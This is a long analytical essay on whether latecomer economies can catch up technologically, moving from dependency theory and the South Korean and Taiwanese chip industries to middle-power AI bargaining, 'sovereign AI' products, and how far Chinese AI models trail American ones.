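Defenders of dependency theory say that its critics attacked a caricature. Kvangraven treats the theory as a research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a family of theories that share a core idea and revise the details around it. Here the core idea is that capitalism tends to widen the gaps between countries. Researchers combine it with a long historical view, attention to what each country produces and how, and a search for the particular obstacles that peripheral economies face. On this reading, the theory held that catch-up was "unlikely and difficult" but not impossible, so a success like South Korea's requires explaining which obstacles gave way and why.

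Kvangraven gives one. Japan, which ruled Korea until 1945, wanted industry there to support its push into China, and after the protests of 1919 it drew Korean businessmen into its plans. Much of that industry was in the north, and the Korean War wrecked a good deal of the rest, so people and habits of government were probably the more useful inheritance. After independence, South Korea protected its markets, bought foreign licences to keep ownership at home, and financed years of trade deficits with money it received for Cold War reasons.

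This is a fair defence of some dependency theorists, but it doesn't fit Frank, who did rule out catch-up for countries closely tied to the core. It is also as hard to refute as Wallerstein's version, since a defender can explain any success afterwards by finding an obstacle that was missing. To be of much use, the theory has to name the obstacles in advance. It then differs little from Gerschenkron's view, and the remaining disagreement is about how likely catch-up is.

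### How South Korea and Taiwan grew

The table gives income per person as a share of the American level, adjusted for price differences. The first two columns come from the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates and the last from the International Monetary Fund, so the changes from one column to the next are approximate.

| | 1960 | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 11% | 38% | 73% |
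| Taiwan | 12% | 43% | 94% |

At market exchange rates, which are the better guide to what they can afford to buy abroad, both are still nearer 40%. The World Bank's *Making a Miracle* (2024) puts South Korea's income per person at under $1,200 in 1960 and about $33,000 in 2023, or growth of about 5.4% a year.

Small differences in growth rates decide whether a country catches up within a lifetime. If a follower starts at a share *s* of the leader's income and grows at rate *g* while the leader grows at rate *h*, the number of years to parity is

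t = ln(1/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h))

Warren lists growth between 1960 and 1973 of 7.1% a year for South Korea, 6.9% for Taiwan, 3.6% for Brazil and 3.1% for the United States. At those rates, South Korea, starting from 11% of the US level, would have needed 58 years to catch up, while Brazil, starting from about 20%, would have needed more than three centuries.

Both governments began with land reform. Taiwan's rulers had fled the Chinese mainland and owed the island's landlords nothing. In 1949 they capped farm rents at 37.5% of the main crop, and in 1953 they made landlords sell rice land above about three hectares, paying them partly in shares of state companies. South Korea limited landholdings to three hectares in 1950. American advisers encouraged both reforms. By the mid-1950s neither country had the powerful landowners described in Dos Santos's loop, and Brenner would have looked for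 that absence.

South Korea's next tool was credit. The military government that took power in 1961 seized control of the commercial banks and steered their lending. In the late 1960s an exporter could borrow at about 6% when an ordinary bank loan cost more than 20%. In return, officials set export targets for products and companies, and President Park Chung-hee reviewed the results at monthly meetings. A company that kept missing its targets could lose the cheap loans. Exports were a good test because a tariff can help a company sell bad television sets at home but not abroad.

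South Korea's government was wary of foreign owners and preferred to borrow money and license technology. It gave companies tax credits for the royalties they paid. The family-owned conglomerates, or *chaebol*, copied mainly from Japan. Samsung, once a noodle-maker, learned to make televisions under licence from the Japanese companies Sanyo and NEC, according to the World Bank's *Middle Income Trap Hinders Progress in 108 Developing Countries* (2024). As companies like Samsung demanded more engineers, the education ministry set targets for universities and paid for more places. Taiwan, by contrast, welcomed foreign factories into an export zone at Kaohsiung in 1966, but it pressed them to buy parts from local firms.

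In Indonesia, manufacturing rose from about 9% of the economy in 1960 to 24% in 2012, and exports of manufactures boomed between 1980 and 1992. Kvangraven attributes much of that boom to Japanese multinationals that used Indonesia as an export base. The technology stayed Japanese, and Indonesia remained a net importer of technology. Industry spread, as Warren expected, but Indonesian companies gained little ability to design new products.

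### Samsung's memory chips

Samsung entered the chip business in 1974, when it bought into a small Korean firm that made simple chips for watches. In February 1983 Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, announced that the company would make dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the working memory of a computer. American and Japanese companies then dominated the market, and the standard chip stored 64 kilobits, or about 64,000 ones and zeros.

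Samsung bought the design for its 64-kilobit chip from Micron, then a small Idaho company that needed cash, and some process technology from Sharp in Japan. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with Korean engineers who had American doctorates and had worked for American chipmakers. They trained colleagues from Korea and worked on the next generation of chips in parallel with a team in Korea. Samsung had the 64-kilobit chip working by the end of 1983, roughly four years after the leaders.

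Then the market collapsed, and the price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from several dollars to about 30 cents by 1985, well below Samsung's costs. Intel gave up on DRAM that year. Samsung kept building factories and covered its losses with bank loans and money from the rest of its group. Texas Instruments sued it over patents in 1986, and Samsung ended up paying royalties.

A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan rescued Samsung, more or less by accident, by pushing Japanese companies to stop selling memory chips below cost. Prices rose, computer makers wanted a supplier outside Japan, and by 1988 Samsung had earned back much of what it had lost. Meanwhile, the South Korean government brought Samsung and its domestic rivals together to develop the 4-megabit chip and paid more than half the cost.

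Samsung's lag shrank with each generation. Accounts differ on the exact intervals, but the lag was about six months for the 4-megabit chip in 1988 and almost zero for the 16-megabit chip. In 1992, less than ten years after starting with a licensed design, Samsung produced the first 64-megabit chip and became the largest seller of DRAM.

Latecomers could catch up in memory chips partly because of the nature of the product. Everybody knew the next chip had to store four times as much. Equipment makers sold the same machines to anyone who could pay. Each generation also made the previous one nearly worthless within a few years, so a newcomer willing to lose money could skip the old generation and prepare for the next.

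### TSMC

Taiwan took longer and left less to private companies. In 1973 the government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a state laboratory meant to bring in technology and pass it to local firms. In 1976 ITRI paid the American electronics company RCA about $3.5 million for a chipmaking process and the training to use it. The process was already old and RCA was losing ground in chips, which helps explain why the company was willing to sell.

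About 40 Taiwanese engineers trained at RCA's plants, then came home to run a pilot factory that opened in 1977. The factory soon produced a higher share of working chips than RCA did. ITRI turned the operation into a company, United Microelectronics, in 1980. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, a Chinese-born engineer who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI.

Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with staff and a factory from ITRI. The state put up about 48% of the money. The Dutch company Philips put up about 28% and contributed technology and the protection of its patents. Wealthy Taiwanese families supplied the rest, some of them only after the government pressed them. TSMC was then about two generations behind the leaders and had no well-known products, so Chang decided that it would make only chips that other companies designed and would never compete with its customers.

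At the time, most chip companies manufactured their own designs in their own factories. TSMC let chip designers start companies without paying for a factory. Hundreds did, and most of the important ones were in the United States. TSMC used the revenue from their orders to improve its processes and learned from their complaints what to fix. In the early 2000s, it developed a major new process itself rather than license one from IBM. It overtook Intel around 2018, about 42 years after the deal with RCA.

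Anyone who cites these cases as grounds for optimism should keep both dates in mind. Samsung needed a decade and TSMC four.

### The dispute over causes

Economists still disagree about how much the two states contributed to growth. The World Bank's 1993 report *The East Asian Miracle* attributed the region's growth mainly to stable prices, high saving, good basic schooling and a strong push to export. It accepted that government-directed lending had sometimes helped, but found that promoting particular industries had generally failed.

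Alice Amsden, in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), had argued nearly the reverse about South Korea. In her account, the government deliberately got prices "wrong", making capital cheap for the industries it wanted, and this worked because it tied subsidies to performance standards. Robert Wade, in *Governing the Market* (1990), made a similar case for Taiwan and asked whether the state had led companies into industries they would otherwise have avoided or had merely followed them. Peter Evans, in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), argued that officials in such states were close enough to business to know what it needed, while a professional civil service kept business from controlling them, so they did not simply hand money to their friends.

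Taiwan's chip industry fits Wade's view well, since the government had to push private investors to put money into TSMC. South Korea is less clear. Samsung's family owners themselves chose to make DRAM, despite many officials' doubts, but Samsung could afford the gamble partly because of two decades of cheap credit. Both cases were also picked in hindsight because they succeeded. In the 1980s, Brazil reserved its market for local computer makers without anything like Korea's export test, and its customers got expensive machines that few foreigners wanted.

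Alwyn Young and Paul Krugman raised a different doubt, about whether there was much of a miracle to explain. Growth accounting splits a country's growth into parts:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Young calculated that output outside farming grew by about 10% a year in South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and 1990, and that productivity accounted for only about two percentage points of that growth. The rest came from more machines, more workers and more schooling. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), Krugman compared this growth with the Soviet Union's and expected it to slow, because a country can't keep raising school enrolment once all its children attend.

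Growth did slow, but the convergence continued. Productivity growth of 2% a year for 24 years also adds up to a substantial gain of about 60%. The method probably understates how much technology was borrowed, because technology that arrives inside an imported machine can be counted as capital. The World Bank's more recent figures suggest that inputs alone would not have been enough. If middle-income countries differed from the United States only in their physical and human capital, their output per worker would be 71% of the American level, rather than the actual 21%. By analogy, a country could have plenty of AI chips and still train mediocre models.

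Bruce Cumings, a historian of Korea, objected in 1984 that explanations based on policy ignored American power. South Korea and Taiwan were front-line states in the Cold War. The United States opened its market to them while tolerating their tariffs, and it gave South Korea nearly $6 billion in economic aid between 1946 and 1978, almost as much as it gave all of Africa.

American patronage was not sufficient for catching up. The Philippines was an American ally with American bases, but it grew by only 2.3% a year between 1960 and 1973, a third of South Korea's rate, according to Warren's table. It also left its landlords in place. Patronage may well have been necessary, though, since nobody has a good example of an economy that followed the Korean path without access to rich countries' markets. Japan's experience suggests that patronage also has limits. Japan was an American ally, but Washington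 used trade pressure against it when it took the lead in memory chips.

### How rare catch-up is

The World Bank counts 34 middle-income economies that have reached high income since 1990, while 108 were still middle-income at the end of 2023. That is about one in four, ignoring countries that became middle-income during the period. More than a third of the 34 were helped by joining the European Union or by newly found oil, which leaves at most 22 that reached high income without either.

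The record is much worse when measured by population. The 34 countries that reached high income have fewer than 250 million people, while those still in the middle-income group have six billion, so only about 4% of the combined population lives in a country that moved up. "High income" is also a modest target. The threshold was $13,845 a year, about 17% of American income, and a country can cross it without leading the world in anything. Average income in the middle-income group has stayed below a tenth of the American level since 1970.

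The World Bank argues that countries catch up in stages. Poor countries grow by investing. At middle income they also need "infusion", bringing in foreign technology and spreading it through the economy, and only later does it make sense to invent. Countries get stuck when they rely on investment for too long or try to innovate too early. Infusion does not have to involve chips: Chile adapted Norwegian salmon farming, and Poland drew on western European technology. Either could be a better example than South Korea for most countries that want to benefit from AI without building a frontier model.

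These numbers support the dependency theorists' claim that latecomers are unlikely to catch up, but also their critics' claim that it is possible. However, they measure only income, and a country can master one technology long before it is rich. Samsung led the world in memory chips when South Koreans still earned well under half as much as Americans.

### What made catch-up possible

The following conditions were present, at least in large part, in South Korea and Taiwan, though two successes are not enough to tell which of them were necessary. Each is listed with a way to check whether it holds for AI.

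1. **Technology was for sale.** Micron, Sharp and RCA all sold designs or processes that a newcomer could learn from. For AI, check how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and whether a local team can learn from them how to train the next model.
2. **Newcomers could buy the tools.** Samsung used the same kinds of machine as its Japanese rivals. Check whether a company outside the United States and China can buy enough current AI chips for a frontier training run, and how long it has to wait.
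3. **The lag shrank from one generation to the next.** Samsung went from about four years to nothing in five generations of chip. Check how many months pass before a follower matches each leading model, and whether that number is falling.
4. **Somebody could afford years of losses.** Samsung had its conglomerate and TSMC had the state and Philips. Compare the cost of several successive frontier models with what a country's largest companies and its government could lose without a crisis.
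5. **Engineers came back.** Both countries relied on people who had trained or worked in the United States. Count the AI researchers who return or stay, as well as those who leave.
6. **Foreign customers bought the product.** Their orders paid for learning and exposed bad work. Check whether a follower's AI companies earn money abroad against the leaders' products.
7. **The government could cut off failures.** Cheap credit in South Korea depended on exports. Check whether subsidies for national AI companies carry a test that outsiders can verify, and whether any company has lost its money for failing it.
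8. **No powerful group at home lived off the old arrangement.** Land reform had seen to that. Check who profits from reselling foreign AI, and whether they can block a local competitor.
9. **The leading power allowed it.** The United States kept its market open to both countries and let them buy its technology. Check what chips and models a country may buy today, and whether the United States or China would still permit the sales if that country came within a generation of the frontier.

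## The view that dependent countries can develop on negotiated terms

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist, and Enzo Faletto, a Chilean one, wrote *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969) in Santiago. They agreed with Dos Santos that a dependent economy gets its momentum from outside. In their definition, the growth of capital in such an economy "cannot find its essential dynamic component inside the system", because the machines and designs come from abroad. But they thought Frank was wrong to expect stagnation. Foreign companies were building factories in São Paulo and Mexico City to sell to local customers, and a company that sells cars to Brazilians does better when Brazilians get richer. Cardoso later called this "associated-dependent development". (He also got to try the bargaining himself, as Brazil's president from 1995 to 2003.)

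Cardoso and Faletto attributed the differences between dependent countries to who held power inside them. In Argentina and Brazil, the ranches and coffee estates belonged to local landowners, so export profits passed through local hands and some of the money went into industry. Foreign companies owned Chile's copper mines. Cardoso and Faletto called such an economy an enclave because the country gained little from it beyond wages and whatever taxes the state could collect.

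Governments could bargain even with foreign companies that operated as enclaves. By the 1950s Chile was taking more than half of the American copper companies' profits in tax, and in 1971 it nationalised the mines. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain", in which a mining company can dictate terms before it digs but loses that power afterwards because it cannot move the mine.

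### Brazil's triple alliance

Peter Evans studied this kind of bargaining in *Dependent Development* (1979), a book about Brazil under the military government that took power in 1964. He described an alliance between the state, multinational companies and a few large Brazilian firms.

The alliance was clearest in petrochemicals. At Camaçari, in the north-east, the government favoured plants in which a state company, a Brazilian private firm and a foreign company each held about a third. The foreign company supplied the technology and got a protected market while risking only a third of the capital. The state supplied raw materials, cheap credit and tariffs, and got a new industry under majority Brazilian ownership. The local firm contributed political contacts and knowledge of the market, and got into a business it could not have afforded alone.

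The state found it much harder to get research from the multinationals, which kept most of it at home. In pharmaceuticals, where new products and brands mattered more and the state had less to offer, foreign companies had bought or displaced most of their Brazilian rivals.

Brazil did better with light aircraft. In 1974 its state-owned manufacturer, Embraer, wanted a partner to license designs to it. Cessna, the largest American seller in Brazil, rejected the terms. Piper accepted them, and Cessna lost most of a valuable market to tariffs. Embraer went on to design its own airliners. Brazil had a market to withhold, more than one seller to choose from, and engineers who could use what they learned.

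The alliance excluded workers. The economy grew by about 11% a year between 1968 and 1973, but the government suppressed unions, and the richest tenth's share of income rose from about 40% in 1960 to 47% in 1970. Foreign loans paid for much of the later growth. After the debt crisis of 1982 the economy stalled, and income per person was lower in 1990 than in 1980.

### How this differs from the other two views

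Frank thought close ties to the core harmed poor countries, which should therefore cut them. Warren thought the same ties brought industry and, in time, independence. Cardoso, Faletto and Evans thought the effect of a tie depends on who negotiates it and what they want. Unlike Frank, they expected real growth, but they differed from Warren in expecting the key technology to keep coming from abroad.

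This view would be weakened if countries that bargained hard ended up with no more skilled engineers, local suppliers or control over prices than similar countries that accepted standard terms, or if good terms regularly collapsed once a country had built its economy around the foreign technology. A harder problem is that people can credit almost any outcome to some domestic coalition afterwards. To prevent this, anyone testing the view has to say in advance which group will press for better terms and what it can withhold.

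### Managed dependence in AI policy

In AI policy, this position mostly concerns middle powers, states such as Australia, Britain and Germany that have some bargaining power but cannot match the frontier alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that these states can preserve a choice between the United States and China if they act together. It recommends that they keep usable alternatives at key layers and open public contracts to each other's companies so that the alternatives have customers. It rejects self-sufficiency and any attempt to match the whole supply chain. Piper was useful to Brazil because it was a usable alternative of this kind.

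Australia has debated this question unusually directly. *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, recommends negotiating terms of access with American developers and making approval for new data centres conditional on Australian access to inference, the compute that runs finished models. The centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* calls the cost of building at the frontier prohibitive and gives priority to influencing how Washington shares models with its allies.

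That article responded to the Trump administration's decision to block foreign access to advanced models. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* drew the opposite lesson from that decision. It argues that agency that depends on bargaining "is not sovereignty; it’s managed dependency", and that Australia should not rely on negotiated access for its most critical systems. The two sides agree about how exposed Australia is but disagree about whether a company's promise is worth much when its government can overrule it.

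The timing of a deal matters too. *Australia's AI Strategy Is Australia* cites Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, who regrets that Australia did not set its own conditions before its gas boom. Households and factories paid more for gas as a result, and Australia began reserving gas for domestic use only about a decade after the damage. Vernon's theory suggests that a host country could instead wait until the data centres are built and then demand more. This would probably work less well than it did with copper, because a data centre needs new chips every few years and its owner can punish a government by withholding them.

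### Leicht and Caffarra on European industry

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed a "compute-for-access" bargain in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A country would host data centres to ease AI developers' shortage of inference capacity, and in return it would get access to frontier models at least as good as the access American commercial customers have.

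Leicht's essay *Alliance Engine* extends the bargain to factories. American developers have the best models, while Europe has industrial data and engineers with manufacturing expertise. Leicht wants European governments to promote and subsidise joint ventures between American developers and European manufacturers, and to relax rules on industrial data. He expects each side to need the other too much to exploit it.

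Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, attacked the plan in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) and *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). A model built into a manufacturer's operations would take in its processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and prices, and would run on an American cloud company's machines. Once the factory depended on that model, the manufacturer would have no alternative. Caffarra argues that profits flow to whoever has better alternatives, and that no contract can prevent this for long. She cites app stores as a precedent. European businesses expected fair treatment because an app store needs apps, but the two stores had two million apps to choose from.

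A standard model of bargaining shows how much depends on the alternatives. If two equally patient parties split the gain from working together, the factory receives

F = f + ½(V − f − d)

where V is their joint gain, f is what the factory could get without this developer, and d is what the developer could get without this factory. Take some invented numbers, with V at 100 a year. The factory could get 70 from an open-weight model, and the developer could earn 10 by selling the compute to someone else.

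| Situation | f | d | Factory receives | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| After integration, no fallback ready | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| After integration, second model kept ready | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |

Leicht's claim of mutual need means that *d* falls too. In this example, the factory without a fallback would get its 80 back only if the developer lost 50 by walking away. One factory is unlikely to make the developer lose that much, but a European agreement covering whole industries and many data centres might, which is a reason to negotiate jointly.

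Leicht's best reply is that Caffarra compares his bargain with an independence that Europe does not have. If frontier models become essential to manufacturing, a German toolmaker that refuses them to protect its secrets will lose its customers. Competition between developers should also limit what any one of them can charge, at least before integration. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* goes further and argues that if models become a commodity, the value will go to the firms that use them best.

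The disagreement depends on how good the substitutes are, and each writer's premise supports the other's case. Caffarra says that open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap with the frontier. If so, a factory can keep a decent fallback, and integration is less likely to lock it in than she fears. Leicht, as Caffarra quotes him, thinks small specialised models do poorly on both cost and quality. If he is right, the factory has little to fall back on, which strengthens her warning. A sensible manufacturer would test a second model every year and keep its own data in a form that another supplier can use. In the example, these precautions are worth up to 20 a year.

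Leicht also wants states to have a fallback. According to Reed, who interviewed him, he proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly a sixth of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were due to spend in 2026. *The Future's Not Set* warns that Washington could break up such a coalition by offering its members separate deals, and that a coalition formed only to bargain would have the same weakness.

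EuroStack, a campaign for European digital infrastructure in which Caffarra is a leading figure, rejects deals that trade data-centre sites for access, and doubts that an American company's promise would survive an executive order. But it accepts the economist Luis Garicano's idea of a shared European open-weight model, somewhat behind the frontier, as insurance. Lawfare similarly suggests that Europe adopt foreign AI while keeping enough skill and compute to replace it, much as Japan has no nuclear weapons but has the industry and materials to build them fairly quickly.

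Some European companies want more than insurance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* that Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on the frontier. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so, but Evans thought a bargaining state needs allies like Mistral, domestic companies with something to gain.

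### What "sovereign AI" products change

Companies now sell governments "sovereign AI" as a way to reduce their dependence. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford brief from July, surveyed the main products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller. Nvidia had helped set up data centres called AI factories in 25 countries, and sovereign AI reportedly brought in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, which adapt its models to local needs but don't let the country inspect or modify the underlying system.

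The cloud products differ more than the shared label suggests.

| Type of cloud | What the customer gains | What stays with the American company |
|---|---|---|
| American company runs it, with added controls | Local storage; in some cases, encryption keys the company cannot use | Ownership, operation and exposure to American law |
| Local partner runs it | A local operator and better protection against American demands for data | The underlying technology |
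| Disconnected from the global network | Local staff and the ability to keep running if the connection is cut | The original technology, and possibly hidden ways to disrupt it |

Two French ventures, S3NS and Bleu, are of the second type. S3NS runs on Google's technology and Bleu on Microsoft's. Amazon's European cloud is a hybrid, with a separate network and staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that, by making this promise, the companies concede that such an order could apply to them.

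These products change more than where systems run, since a hospital on a disconnected cloud is much less exposed to a sudden stoppage. They do far less about dependency in the sense of losing the ability to build. Moving from Nvidia's software to a rival's means rewriting a lot of code, and the rival is usually American too. The products may still help some local developers build, because they have given them access to AI chips for the first time. The brief relies on public information about a handful of companies, so it cannot show whether those developers are now building things they could not build before.

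### Spain and Chile

Spain and Chile both have active AI policies, but neither is close to the frontier. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, compares them to distinguish using AI from controlling it. He keeps the comparison general and offers it only as an illustration. The table uses his layers and adds specific institutions and projects.

| Layer | Spain controls | Spain does not control | Chile controls | Chile does not control |
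|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | National funds and a share of EU programmes | The private capital behind frontier AI | Conditions for foreign investors | Most capital for large projects, and where the profits go |
| Chips | Its own public purchases | Design and manufacture | Copper supplies | Design and manufacture |
| Computing | Access to MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona | Most commercial cloud services | Permits, land and water for data centres; small research machines | Most commercial cloud services and all frontier-scale compute |
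| Models | ALIA, a family of open-weight models trained in Barcelona | Frontier models | The adaptation of Latam-GPT, a regional model | Frontier models, and Meta's Llama, on which Latam-GPT builds |
| Use by firms | Training and support for small companies | The design and price of imported tools | Training and support for small companies | The design and price of imported tools |
| Rules | Enforcement at home and a vote on EU law | Global technical standards | National law and policy | Global technical standards |

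The largest practical difference is in computing and models. Engineers in Barcelona trained ALIA from scratch on a machine with about 4,500 Nvidia chips. The largest frontier clusters have well over 100,000, so this approach won't produce a frontier model. But the engineers had to assemble the data, run the training and fix what went wrong, as Samsung's engineers did with memory chips. The Latam-GPT team, led by Chile's national AI centre, started with a model Meta had already trained. They learned to adapt it to the region, which is useful but teaches less about how to build the next model.

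Herrera concludes that EU membership changes the form of Spain's dependence without removing it. This is a slight problem for Cardoso and Faletto, because Spain's advantages over Chile come at least as much from belonging to a large bloc as from who holds power at home. Chile leads Latin American rankings of AI policy and research, but it bargains with the cloud companies largely by itself.

Chile's data centres resemble its old copper enclave. Foreign companies own the equipment and import most of it, and a finished site employs few people. Chile can still win concessions. In 2024 an environmental court partly revoked Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago, and Google dropped the plan and said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Residents had fought the original plan to protect their water supply, but it is harder to name a Chilean group that would fight as hard for computing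 time or engineering jobs.

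## Whether followers can copy the frontier

Samsung narrowed the gap with each generation of memory chip until it caught up. Chinese AI developers are attempting something similar with far less compute than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

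A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to get more out of each chip to catch up. It can invent better methods, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

### Inventing and reproducing methods

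Scarcity can make developers inventive. DeepSeek, for example, found cheaper ways to handle long texts and to train models by trial and error. A small developer also loses less when a risky design fails, because its training runs cost less. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, reported that its K3 model of July 2026 turned compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 had a year earlier. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, treats this as a sign of a Chinese advantage in efficiency. But the figure compares Moonshot only with its own earlier model, and American developers were improving too.

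Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster than leaders. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute at larger scale. Leaders can also pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

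Reproducing someone else's method is quicker than developing it, partly because the follower already knows that it works. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 may have used a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

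Copying still takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. American developers can also copy Chinese ones, especially when the Chinese models are open-weight. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research compute. Epoch AI concludes that neither inventing nor reproducing methods is likely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

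### Distillation, and the dispute over it

Distillation, by contrast, clearly favours the follower. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The leader has already paid for the research behind those answers, and it cannot benefit from distillation in the same way because nobody sells a model better than its own.

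It is hard to measure how much compute distillation saves. Smaller Alibaba models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers matched the scores of conventionally trained models with several times less compute on a graduate-level science test, and hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. This wide range suggests that a single test is a poor guide to the savings. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold.

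A follower can copy only so much this way. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale training by trial and error.

A follower doesn't need many answers from a model to distil it. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Anthropic said in September 2026 that nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). Those exchanges would total about four billion tokens if they averaged only 20 each.

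*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals are catching up. Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress distillation's role. Moonshot denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original changes to the model's design. Interconnects also thought distillation had contributed little to K3.

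The best evidence so far comes from what happened when OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead, which suggests that distillation helps. These accounts come from anonymous insiders. Z.ai also partly worked around the problem by releasing GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model whose new design, it says, matches models three or four times the size.

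Distillation probably matters more than Moonshot admits and less than Anthropic implies. How much it matters also affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown Chinese capability from capability that derives from American models, chips and know-how. A Chinese developer could keep improving its homegrown capability during an American pause, but it would soon run out of new American answers to copy.

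### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *m* has a capability C, and each test *b* has a difficulty D and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

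score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the scores together. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get 50%. If the slope *a* were 0.2, for example, a model eight points above the test's difficulty would get 83%.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of three months, or seven points. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or eight points. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

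Public tests flatter the followers. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind in the first half of 2026 where anyone could see the questions, and eight to ten months behind where the questions were private. Developers may train on tasks that resemble the public tests. (Some of the difference may have a duller cause. To keep private questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform slightly worse.)

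Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end web coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 was more skeptical in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry. Even on those 35, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 only 12 times. It also trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a hard mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI.

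UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing bodies, found a larger difference in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best models did in 20 cases on average.

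The table compares the main figures. The cyber estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which also covers furniture assembly, a test of visual reasoning. The US government's estimate for DeepSeek V4 comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the K3 estimate is scaling01's.

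| What the test covers | Model | Date in 2026 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, American government measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | about 8 |
| Cyber skills, British government measure | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July | 4 to 7 |
| General capability, Epoch's index (preliminary) | Kimi K3 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Best open-weight models | September | about 7 |
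| Cyber skills, Epoch's measure | GLM-5.3 | October | 6 to 7 |

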